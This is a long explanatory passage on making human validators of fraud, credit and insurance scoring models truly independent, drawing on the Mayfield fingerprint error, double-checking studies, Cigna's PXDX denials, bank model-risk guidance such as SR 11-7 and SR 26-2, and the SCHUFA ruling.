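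For single cases, the benefits agency can build this authority into its payment software, so that no deduction or penalty goes ahead until the validator has approved the finding. The agency must also decide what happens if the validator hasn't answered by the deadline. MiDAS treated a claimant's silence as proof of fraud, and an agency would make a similar mistake if it treated a validator's silence as approval. The safe default depends on the decision. The claimant keeps her benefit while the agency waits, but the insurer's customer has no kitchen floor until the insurer pays. The insurer should therefore release the payment, or part of it, when the time for review runs out.

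The validator should also be able to suspend the system when many findings share a fault. Suppose he rejects 30 findings in a week because they all rest on averaged wages. If he can only reject findings one at a time, the model will keep flagging people faster than he can clear them. The agency could let him suspend all findings of that type for ten days while the board decides whether to continue.

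Validators make mistakes too, so somebody must be able to overrule them. That person shouldn't be the fraud director, who would be judging a challenge to her own department. She can appeal to a board member with no savings target, who should give signed, written reasons. The agency should count these reversals, because a validator whom the board overrules in 40 cases out of 50 either is poor at the job or has no real authority.

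Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and interrupt the system. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Few other provisions of the Act require a second check on each classification.

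### Rotation and random assignment

Even a validator with a secure job and the power to stop a decision may collude with the person whose work he checks. If Ben reviews all of Anna's fraud findings, she needs only his cooperation to get a false one approved. Suppose the agency instead picks a reviewer for each finding at random from Ben and four honest colleagues, and an honest reviewer catches a false finding half the time. The probability that a false finding gets through is then 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/2), or 60%, and the probability that five in a row get through is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

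The random draw works only if nobody can get around it. The software should choose the reviewer after Anna has signed her finding, and it should record every case that a reviewer hands back or swaps. Otherwise Ben can wait for her cases to come up and offer to take them. The draw also can't help if all five reviewers want to please the same manager, or if all five misread the same rule.

Rotation means replacing the validator after a fixed period, before it grows too close to the client. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, yet 29% of readings still falsely showed compliance. The plant also chose the next firm, so a reputation for leniency still helped firms win work. Rotation is therefore a poor substitute for taking the choice of validator away from the client.

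Replacing validators often also loses the knowledge they have built up. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they must first learn a client's books. A reviewer of single benefit claims needs to learn little about each new claimant, so the agency can draw a new reviewer for every case. A firm that validates the whole model may need months to understand it and could reasonably stay for several years, provided that someone else decides when it leaves.

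## Running the review so that the validator really judges

Suppose the benefits agency's software draws Ben to check one of Anna's fraud findings. Nobody can punish him for rejecting it, and he earns the same either way. He opens the file, and the first screen shows the model's score of 87, Anna's conclusion and three paragraphs of her reasons. When he turns to the wage records, he checks whether they fit Anna's account instead of working out for himself what happened, and he will probably find that they fit.

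### How the FBI confirmed the wrong fingerprint

After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag and sent images of it to the FBI. The FBI's computer compared the print with those of tens of millions of people and produced a list of candidates that included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners agreed that the print was his. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, gives the dates in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day.

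Fingerprint examiners are supposed to analyse the print from the crime scene before they compare it with a suspect's. Justice Department OIG's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* could check whether the first examiner, Green, had done this, because he had to mark seven features of the crime-scene print for the computer search before he saw Mayfield's. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of the seven, each time making it more like Mayfield's. Daoud's print later showed that Green had marked four of those five correctly the first time. Of the 15 points of agreement with Mayfield's print that Green eventually listed, five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General called this circular reasoning, because Green was reading features of the clear print into the blurred one.

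The second examiner, Massey, knew that Green had declared a match. The third, unit chief Wieners, did not do a full examination and admitted that his high regard for the other two had biased him. A panel of outside fingerprint experts concluded that knowledge of Green's answer had tainted both reviews.

The Justice Department OIG was more cautious about Massey, the only formal verifier. He had declined an interview and left no notes, which FBI policy had not required. He didn't depend on Green for work or promotion, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. Kenneth Moses, an independent expert appointed by the court, made the same mistake, and he also knew the FBI's answer. He later recalled that when he found eight shared features, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". But Mayfield's print and the true source's were extraordinarily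 alike, with as many as ten features in similar positions, so an examiner who knew nothing of the FBI's conclusion might have been fooled too. The case is therefore strong evidence that seeing Mayfield's print influenced Green, but weaker evidence that knowing Green's answer influenced Massey.

The prints were similar partly because a computer search of a huge database finds the innocent people whose prints are most likely to confuse an examiner. One member of the outside panel had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years of investigating complaints about them, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. Fraud models create the same difficulty. The honest claims they flag are the ones that look most like fraud, so Ben's cases are harder to judge than the average claim.

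### Experts who reversed their own decisions

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested whether experienced examiners can ignore what they have heard about a case. For each of five fingerprint experts, who averaged 17 years of experience, they retrieved from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had judged a match in 2000. A colleague then gave the expert that pair during normal work, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for a judgement based only on the prints. The experts had agreed months earlier to be tested at some unannounced time, but did not know that this was the test.

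Only one expert called the prints a match again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts, who examined all five pairs without the story, called every one a match.

Only five experts took part, and the false story they were told was about as strong as such a story can be. No one asked them to re-examine their old cases without a story, so some of the four changes could be ordinary inconsistency. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners sometimes reached different conclusions when they saw the same prints again. Still, three outright reversals in five cases would be a lot of inconsistency. The experts were told to ignore the background and mostly failed, so the agency has to keep Anna's answer off Ben's screen rather than just tell him to disregard it.

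### When a second pair of eyes adds little

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a child's medicine, since a misplaced decimal point can kill. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these. In an independent check, each nurse goes through every step separately, at a different time (Hospital + Healthcare, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*). Only 36 of the 3,563 doses (1%) got one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a "primed" check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence her, such as the dose she had worked out. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

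Where the hospital required double-checks, they made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes. Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps nurses who ask for a second opinion are more willing to listen to it. But nurses chose which doses to double-check, so those doses may have differed in other ways.

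The 36 independent checks are too few to tell whether such checks work, and the wider research doesn't settle the question either. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies of varying quality. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, the review found insufficient evidence that two checks are better than one, and most of the comparative studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

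Besides being swayed, a second checker may try less hard. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. One possible cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because someone else is too. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had people search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. People who thought they were working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups searched nearly all of each board and said they had made an effort, so those with the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention. A supervisor watching them would have noticed nothing wrong.

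Training in AI does not remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT they were free to ignore. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The experiment was small, used written cases, and included more errors than a good system would make, but an agency's validators will seldom have had as much training as these doctors.

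### A procedure for one case

To get an independent judgement from Ben, the agency can divide his review into six steps and have the software enforce their order.

1. The software gives Ben the evidence, including the claimant's weekly reports, her employer's payroll and her own explanation. It leaves out the score, the fraud label, and Anna's name and notes.
2. It asks an open question, such as "In which weeks did this claimant work, and did she knowingly misreport any of them?" The question "Is this fraud finding correct?" would give the answer away.
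3. Ben lists the facts he relies on and the document each comes from. He then chooses between "fraud", "no fraud" and "not enough evidence", and the software locks his entry.
4. The software shows him the score, Anna's finding and her reasons.
5. Ben may change his answer, but only by adding an entry that names the fact or argument that changed his mind. His original entry stays in the file.
6. If he and Anna both find fraud, the agency may act. If they disagree, or if either of them lacks evidence, the agency takes no money and sends the claim to a third reviewer.

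*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* similarly advises the second nurse to work from the doctor's original order and to finish her own check before looking at the first nurse's.

The locked entry in step 3 comes from the Mayfield case. Investigators could trace how Green's reading had shifted only because the computer search happened to require an early record, and they had no such record for Massey. The Justice Department OIG's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* recommended that examiners record what they see in a print before they study the suspect's, and that verifiers document their work as fully as the first examiner. The Inspector General thought that writing down each difference between the prints might also have made the examiners notice how many there were.

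Ben needs the option of "not enough evidence" because people who must choose between yes and no will sometimes guess. FBI examiners who could neither match a print to a suspect nor rule him out usually declared the print of no value. The Inspector General's consultants worried that an examiner in a terrorism case might instead declare a match for fear of letting a bomber go. When Ben answers "not enough evidence", the agency should treat the finding as unconfirmed, unlike MiDAS, which treated missing replies as proof.

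Leaving information out of the file also keeps Ben from being swayed by true but irrelevant facts. After the FBI's examiners had identified Mayfield, they learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. Wieners conceded that the examiners might have reconsidered the identification more sceptically if the suspect had been a washing-machine repairman. If Ben reads that the claimant's brother once committed benefit fraud, he too may review the decision less sceptically.

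If Ben sees only flagged claims, he will guess that the model flagged them, even with the score hidden. The FBI's reformers proposed giving verifiers one disguised check per case report. Each of these packages would include decoy prints, and up to 10% would contain no match at all. The Justice Department OIG pointed out that verifiers would soon learn which check was disguised and relax for the rest. It preferred to scatter non-matching pairs among all checks and have someone other than the first examiner choose them. The agency can easily do this by mixing in claims that the model did not flag. If it adds 250 of these to its 1,000 flagged claims, four out of five of Ben's cases will still be flagged, so he will remain somewhat suspicious. But he can no longer assume that somebody has already found fraud, and he may find fraud that the model missed.

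### When the validator should see the answer first

In informed review, the validator reads the generator's answer and reasons from the start, which is faster than blind review. If Ben needs 10 minutes to check Anna's reasoning and 25 to reach his own view, a thousand claims take 167 hours with informed review and 417 with blind review. Informed review can also reveal faulty reasoning that a blind reviewer would never see. If the file contains averaged wages like those in Michigan, a blind review may lead Ben to conclude, as MiDAS did, that the claimant hid her earnings. If he reads the model's explanation and it mentions the averaging, he can see that the figures don't show when she worked.

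This is why the procedure reveals Anna's reasons in step 4 instead of hiding them permanently. Ben's blind judgement makes his errors less correlated with hers, and the joint-failure formula shows how much that correlation raises the chance that both fail. Reading her reasons afterwards lets him find mistakes in how she and the model reached their answer. The blind judgement has to come first because he can't forget her reasons once he has read them.

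Not every case needs both stages. Dror and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which emotional background information swayed university students' judgements of ambiguous fingerprints but had little effect on their judgements of clear ones. That suggests saving blind review for cases where the evidence is open to interpretation or a mistake would do serious harm.

| What the validator is checking | Review that fits | Reason |
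|---|---|---|
| Whether a claimant meant to deceive | Blind, then informed | The evidence is ambiguous, so a known answer can easily sway the validator |
| A penalty large enough to cost someone their home | Blind, then informed | Fifteen extra minutes cost little compared with the harm |
| The arithmetic of an overpayment | Informed | Ben can redo the sum and get a definite answer |
| The reasons given in a letter to the claimant | Informed | The reasons are what he has to check |
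| A sample of claims used to measure the model's accuracy | Blind | Labels influenced by the score would make the model look better than it is |

The agency should set these categories in advance. If Anna could exempt a claim from blind review because it seemed clear, she would do so most often when she was most confident, and confident examiners can be wrong. Green, for example, approved an affidavit that called his mistaken match a "100% identification".

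The FBI settled on a mixture of this kind. According to Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*, which quotes the Inspector General's follow-up report, the laboratory now documents analysis and comparison separately and uses blind verification in certain cases, including those that depend on a single identification.

### Settling a disagreement

At the FBI, if a verifier disagreed with the first examiner, a supervisor had to resolve the dispute. Wieners said he had never had to resolve one since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Perhaps the first examiners were careful because they knew someone would check their work. But as the Justice Department OIG observed, verification may also have screened out very little. A verifier who disagreed was implying that a colleague had made an error, and risked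 a supervisor deciding that the verifier was wrong instead.

The Justice Department OIG suggested that when a verifier disagrees, examiners with no previous part in the case should start again. This would replace treating the disagreement as a conflict to resolve, since the verifier can be talked into agreeing. The FBI needed a fresh examination in April 2004, when the Spanish police reported that the print did not match Mayfield's. Instead, it defended its answer at a meeting in Madrid without first learning the full basis of the Spanish objection or having a new examiner look at the prints.

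In the benefits agency, the third reviewer should also judge the claim before reading what Anna and Ben wrote. She should then identify the fact they disagree about. If Anna thinks the claimant worked in week ten and Ben doesn't, the agency can ask the employer. Checking the fact is better than taking a two-to-one vote, since three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert would have outvoted the Spanish police, who were right. If the evidence that would settle the matter no longer exists, the agency should not impose a penalty for fraud, though it may still recover an overpayment that nobody disputes.

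The software should keep all three judgements, whatever the outcome. The rate at which validators overturn findings is one measure of whether the arrangement works, and the agency can't calculate it if reviewers settle their differences informally before anyone writes anything down.

### How long a real review takes

None of these steps helps if Ben has only seconds for each claim. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. An algorithm checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of conditions for which the test or treatment was appropriate. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of Cigna's doctors, who rejected such claims in batches with an electronic signature. One former Cigna doctor said that rejecting 50 at a time took only 10 seconds. Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied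 more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors 100 hours, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes each. One doctor signed 121,000 denials in the two months, which would have taken more than six years of full-time work at six minutes each. State laws and regulations often require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. On this account, the doctor was separate from the generator but contributed only a signature.

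Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures, which former Cigna doctors said were counts of denials. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents in May 2023, and policyholders sued the company over PXDX in federal court in California that July.

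A few minutes of review might have changed the outcome of one of the 300,000 or so denials, and perhaps of many others if it was typical. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would probably have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

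An average of 1.2 seconds is good evidence that nobody read the files, but a longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about them. The nurses spent 6.4 minutes on each double-check and mostly confirmed what a colleague had told them. If Ben had to keep each file open for ten minutes, he would learn to do something else while he waited. It is better to time a few careful reviewers on ordinary claims and plan from the result. If a proper review takes 25 minutes and the agency can pay for 250 hours a year, it can validate 600 claims. With 1,000 flagged claims, it must hire more reviewers or act on fewer flags. The Inspector General similarly warned the FBI that its laboratory would need more staff or fewer cases for examiners to document their work properly.

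### Rules that require a fresh judgement

Under a US Department of Labor regulation on employee benefits, someone whose employer's health plan refuses a claim can appeal, and the reviewer must not defer to the first decision. The reviewer may be neither the person who made that decision nor that person's subordinate. The plan must consider everything the patient submits, including evidence that the first decision-maker never saw. If the refusal rests on a medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a suitably trained health professional. This professional may be neither someone the plan consulted for the first decision nor a subordinate of anyone it consulted then.

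This addresses several faults in the Mayfield review, since it requires a new person, allows new evidence and gives the first decision no special weight. It does not require blind review, though, and the Dror experiment suggests that a reviewer who has read the first decision will find it hard to disregard. It also applies only on appeal. If 5% of 300,000 denied patients appeal, 15,000 get a fresh review and the other 285,000 get only the first decision.

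Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two people to separately verify certain biometric matches, such as a face picked out of a crowd, before anyone acts on them, so the person concerned doesn't have to complain. The exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can get someone locked up, applies only if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

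The word "separately" rules out two officers looking at the screen together and agreeing. But the paragraph does not specify whether the second officer may know the first one's answer, and both will normally know the system's. An organisation that wants two independent judgements rather than just two signatures could show each officer the face from the crowd beside six similar photographs, without marking the one the system chose, and ask which, if any, shows the same person.

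## Validating risk scores in banks, insurers and public agencies

Ben judges one claim at a time, so he can work through hundreds of files without learning whether the agency should be using its fraud model at all. The purpose of system validation is to answer that question. Banks have a detailed routine for it because a bank that badly misjudges how many borrowers will default can fail. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, that American banks followed for 15 years.

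The 2011 US guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, divides validation into three components (OCC, 2011). Validators check whether the model's design makes sense (conceptual soundness), whether its predictions came true (outcomes analysis) and whether it still works in daily use (ongoing monitoring). US supervisors replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 but kept all three components. An insurer or a benefits agency can run the same checks, though it will find it harder than a bank does to learn what the right answers were.

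### Checking the design

Suppose a bank has a new model that uses a personal loan application to predict the chance that the borrower will default within a year. Before the bank uses the model, the validator reads the developers' documents and checks whether their data suit its purpose. If the data cover only people who borrowed in branches, the model may misjudge people who apply online.

The validator then goes through the assumptions one by one. Someone who knows the business can judge some of them quickly. For example, anyone who had handled a claim from a worker laid off mid-quarter could have objected to MiDAS's averaging of wages. The developers can explain why they made each choice, but the OCC warned against treating them as objective or as the only source.

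Next she tests how the model behaves. In sensitivity analysis, she changes an input slightly and sees how far the output moves. If raising an applicant's income from £30,000 to £30,100 moves the predicted chance of default from 4% to 9%, the model is unstable. She also changes several inputs together, since they can interact unexpectedly, and tries extreme values to find where the predictions stop making sense.

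A model can pass all these tests and still predict the wrong number of defaults. The bank has to compare the model's predictions with actual defaults to find out.

### A back-test by score band

In a back-test, the validator compares the model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build it. Developers also test a model on borrowers from the original period whose records they set aside. The OCC rightly did not accept this second test as a substitute for a back-test, because those borrowers lived through the same economy as the borrowers whose records the developers used to build the model.

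Here is a back-test of 10,000 loans, one year after the bank made them:

| Score band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Observed defaults | Observed rate | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (safest) | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 38 | 0.95% | −0.3 |
| B | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 96 | 3.2% | +0.6 |
| C | 2,000 | 6% | 120 | 168 | 8.4% | +4.5 |
| D (riskiest) | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 72 | 7.2% | −4.7 |
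| All | 10,000 | 3.7% | 370 | 374 | 3.74% | +0.2 |

The standard deviation measures how far a count typically differs from its expected value by chance. For n loans that each have a probability p of default, it is √(np(1−p)). In band C this is √(2,000 × 0.06 × 0.94), or 10.6, so the 48 extra defaults are about 4.5 standard deviations.

The model predicted 48 too few defaults in band C and 48 too many in band D. These errors cancel out, so a manager who reports only the total can truthfully say that the model was out by 4 defaults in 370. The model also ranked the two bands in the wrong order, since borrowers in band D, supposedly the riskiest, defaulted less often than those in band C. Validators test the ranking and the predicted rates separately, because a recession might double every band's default rate, making all the predicted rates wrong even if the ranking was still right.

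Real default counts vary more than the formula predicts, because it assumes that borrowers default independently, and a factory closure can push 30 people in the same town into default together. A gap of two standard deviations may therefore mean little. Still, a bad year would be unlikely to make band C worse and band D better.

The validator therefore looks for a cause in each band. Perhaps the bank had begun advertising to self-employed people, whose incomes vary, and most of them were placed in band C. Band D is harder to interpret because the bank refuses most applicants in it, but its loan officers make exceptions for people who seem reliable in ways the application form doesn't capture. The officers' judgement may explain the low default rate, and the model's predictions may be right for everyone they turned away.

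A bank can't fully back-test a model for long-term loans, such as 25-year mortgages, until the model is long out of date, so the OCC recommended adding early-warning measures. For example, a bank could count borrowers who miss one of their first three payments.

### Monitoring a model and taking it out of use

A model that passed validation in January can fail by June because the customers, products or data have changed. Part of monitoring is clerical. Somebody has to check that the data still arrive complete, that a field labelled "monthly income" hasn't started to contain annual income, and that nobody has altered the program without approval.

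Validators can also run a second model on the same applications and investigate where the two differ. Agreement between the models is only partly reassuring, because two models trained on the same credit records can make the same mistake. The OCC cautioned banks against taking too much comfort from such agreement.

Overrides, where staff reject the model's output, are especially informative. If the officers who approved those 1,000 band D loans consistently predict default better than the model, the bank should find out what they know and add it to the model. The OCC treated a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, as a sign that a model needs revision.

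The bank should decide before the back-test what result would make it act, for the same reason that the benefits agency should choose its measures before the manager sets her threshold. It can respond to the failure in band C by sending those applications to a loan officer, capping the loans at £2,000, or adding a margin to the predicted rate while the developers repair the model. The OCC expected banks to run a revised model alongside the old one and compare both with actual outcomes before switching. If nobody can repair the model, the bank should withdraw it.

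SR 11-7 gave risk-control staff the power to make that happen. They could also let a business unit use an unvalidated model temporarily, subject to deadlines and limits. Under the British Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), validators make recommendations and a separate body decides on approval. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's federal financial supervisor, OSFI, also describes the reviewer and the approver as separate roles. It asks institutions retiring a model to warn everyone who uses it, keep it for a time as a fallback and watch for effects elsewhere. For example, a bank's debt collectors may have been using a withdrawn credit score to decide whom to call.

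### How a score can appear to confirm itself

Band D illustrates the selective labels problem, which the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named in 2017. The bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, so its earlier decisions determine which predictions it can check. Suppose 6,000 people applied with band D scores, the officers approved 1,000 of them, and 72 of those borrowers defaulted. The model predicted that 12% of all the applicants, or 720 people, would default. If that was correct, 648 of the 5,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, or about 13%. But the back-test results would be the same if the refused applicants were just like the approved ones, in which case only 7.2% of them would have defaulted and the bank turned away thousands of good customers.

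The bank can find out by lending to some of the people it would have refused, as long as it chooses them at random. If it approves 500 of the 5,000, it should see about 65 defaults in one case and 36 in the other. At a loss of £1,500 each, 65 defaults would cost £97,500, less the interest from the 435 people who repaid. Smaller loans would make the test cheaper and would be fairer to borrowers who might struggle, but they might also be easier to repay, so the test could underestimate defaults on loans of the usual size.

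Lenders often try to avoid this cost by using the records of similar people who got loans to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. This technique, called reject inference, assumes that the two groups differ only in ways the bank has recorded, and the bank doesn't know whether that is true of band D. A credit bureau's record of how refused applicants repaid other lenders is a better source, but it covers only people who found another lender.

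With fraud, the feedback can be worse, because the score determines where investigators look. For example, a benefits agency might have 10,000 claims in the north of a region and 10,000 in the south, with 200 frauds in each. Past investigators concentrated on the north, so the model gives northern claims higher scores, and the agency carries out 900 of its 1,000 investigations there. If the score is no better than chance within each area, investigators find fraud in 2% of the claims they open, or 18 frauds in the north and 2 in the south.

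The agency records every claim it didn't investigate as honest. Its files now contain nine times as much fraud in the north, and developers who build next year's model from these files will conclude that a northern claim is nine times as likely to be fraudulent. Next year's investigators will go north again and find more fraud there, which will seem to confirm the model. The agency could discover the mistake by dividing the number of frauds found by the number of investigations, which gives 2% in both districts. This check is harder with a score that combines 40 facts about each claimant, because the agency will have investigated hardly any low-scoring claims to compare.

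The remedy is again a random sample chosen without using the score. The insurer flags 500 of its 10,000 claims and pays the other 9,500. If it investigates 950 of these at random and finds 5 frauds, it can estimate that it missed about 50 in all. That estimate is rough, because the sample could easily have contained 2 frauds or 9 by chance.

The validator should draw the sample, and investigators shouldn't know which claims came from it, or they may search those less thoroughly. Most sampled claimants will be honest, so the insurer should check documents before it orders an intrusive inspection, such as lifting a floor. Random investigation burdens honest customers, which is a real objection to it. But an insurer that never investigates at random still troubles the honest customers it wrongly flags, and it doesn't know how many frauds it misses.

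### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Under SR 11-7, the people validating a model were expected to have no responsibility for developing or using it and no stake in whether it passed. The guidance was less strict about organisational structure than many banks assumed. The OCC described independence as a way to align incentives, "not an end in itself", and wanted examiners to judge it by what validators did. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and carried out further tests. The OCC also suggested ways to support independence, such as linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews and having them report to someone with enough influence to get problems fixed.

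On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies kept effective challenge, their term for critical analysis by objective experts with enough independence and standing to force changes. They also named mismatched incentives between development and validation groups as a possible conflict of interest. But they dropped the expectation that validators have no responsibility for model development or use. They wrote that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

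The agencies also narrowed the guidance. They now expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. Their definition of a model excludes software that merely applies fixed rules, so it probably wouldn't cover a bank's version of MiDAS. They also excluded generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to work out suitable controls themselves. Other kinds of AI remain covered. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

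Supervisors cannot enforce SR 26-2. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads the bank to break the law or engage in an unsafe practice.

Supporters of the change argue that the old guidance wasted effort. KPMG, a firm that advises banks, complains that it kept validators busy on low-risk models and encouraged box-ticking tests. Orrick reports industry feedback that examiners applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The nurses' double-checks also give some support to judging validation by its rigour rather than its structure, since the two people involved seldom made separate judgements. A practitioner in ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* warns banks that the new framework offers "flexibility, not a pass".

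The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that before the 2008 financial crisis banks relied on models without enough independent challenge. Its author accepts that SR 11-7 was a bad fit for language models but objects to removing a framework without replacing it. The author expects that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their AI systems.

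An examiner can check in an hour who validates a model and whom they report to, but needs weeks and considerable skill to judge whether a 90-page validation report is rigorous. Moore and colleagues found that a role can bias even an honest judgement, so a validator who reports to the head of lending could write an otherwise thorough report that is too lenient about the most important assumption. Separate reporting lines remove this source of bias, though they don't guarantee a good review. A bank would be wise to keep them for the models that could most harm it or its customers, even if its supervisor doesn't require them.

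Under SR 26-2, a bank may give light oversight to models it considers immaterial, based on their purpose and how much business depends on them. *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026), from the modelling software company MathWorks, argues that this moves the risk to the decision about which models are material. The argument serves the company's interests, but it is right. If the head of lending can label her own model immaterial, she decides how closely it is checked. The bank needs somebody else to approve that label and to review it when the business changes, since a model that scored 200 loans in a trial may score 200,000 two years later.

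### Britain, the euro area and Canada

Other supervisors have stayed closer to the 2011 approach.

| Rules | Main coverage | Independence of validators | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 11-7 (2011–2026) | Banks | No responsibility for development or use, and no stake in the result | Not mentioned |
| US, SR 26-2 (since April 2026) | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Enough to stay objective, with no set structure | Excluded |
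| UK, SS1/23 (since May 2024) | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital | Separate reporting lines | Not excluded |
| European Central Bank guide | Large euro-area banks' capital models | Separate staff at least, and usually separate units | Not its subject |
| Canada, E-23 (from May 2027) | Banks and insurers, among others | Review independent of development | AI included |

In supervisory statement SS1/23, which sets out the British principles, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects validators to work independently of the model's developers and owner, and to have access to the board. The authority also expects someone independent to reassess how risky each model is, which answers the objection about materiality labels. Banks that rely on complex fixed rules for important decisions should consider applying the same controls to those rules. The authority has updated the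 statement since 2023, and its *LIAF01/26* (2026) extended the statement's use to stress-test models from 16 April 2026. The statement does not cover insurers.

The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, revised its guide to internal models in 2025. The guide covers the models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, and it follows EU standards that recognise three ways to separate a model's developers from its validators. The two groups may work in separate units under different senior managers, in separate units under the same senior manager or, at smaller banks, as separate staff within one unit with extra safeguards. These rules do not cover ordinary marketing scores, even those that affect many customers.

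OSFI's guideline requires model review to be independent of model development, but institutions may use either their own staff or an objective outside party. Reviewers may confirm or challenge the model's risk rating, and the guideline covers AI throughout. It also covers insurers, so a Canadian insurer with a claims-fraud score would have to follow it, whereas a British insurer does not have to follow SS1/23. OSFI issued the guideline in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. Until then, a 2017 guideline applies to deposit-taking institutions (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Client Advisory*).

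### When producing the score is already the decision

These rules all concern how institutions manage their models. EU data protection law also gives rights to the person being scored, and in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide who must uphold them. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor rating from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

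The court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The law generally forbids decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them with safeguards, or the person has explicitly agreed. The court was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know the formula.

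The lender formally made the decision, but according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The EU court did not say what proportion of refusals would count as drawing strongly on a score, so a lender has to judge for itself. A lender whose officers refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants below the cut-off will have trouble arguing that the officers decide anything. It has a better case if they refuse 600 after looking at payslips and bank statements.

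The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how little a review by officials can add. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should examine. In 2020 the national data protection authority found that the office had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as an indicator. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that an official examined the applications with the highest risk scores but received no information about why the model had selected them.

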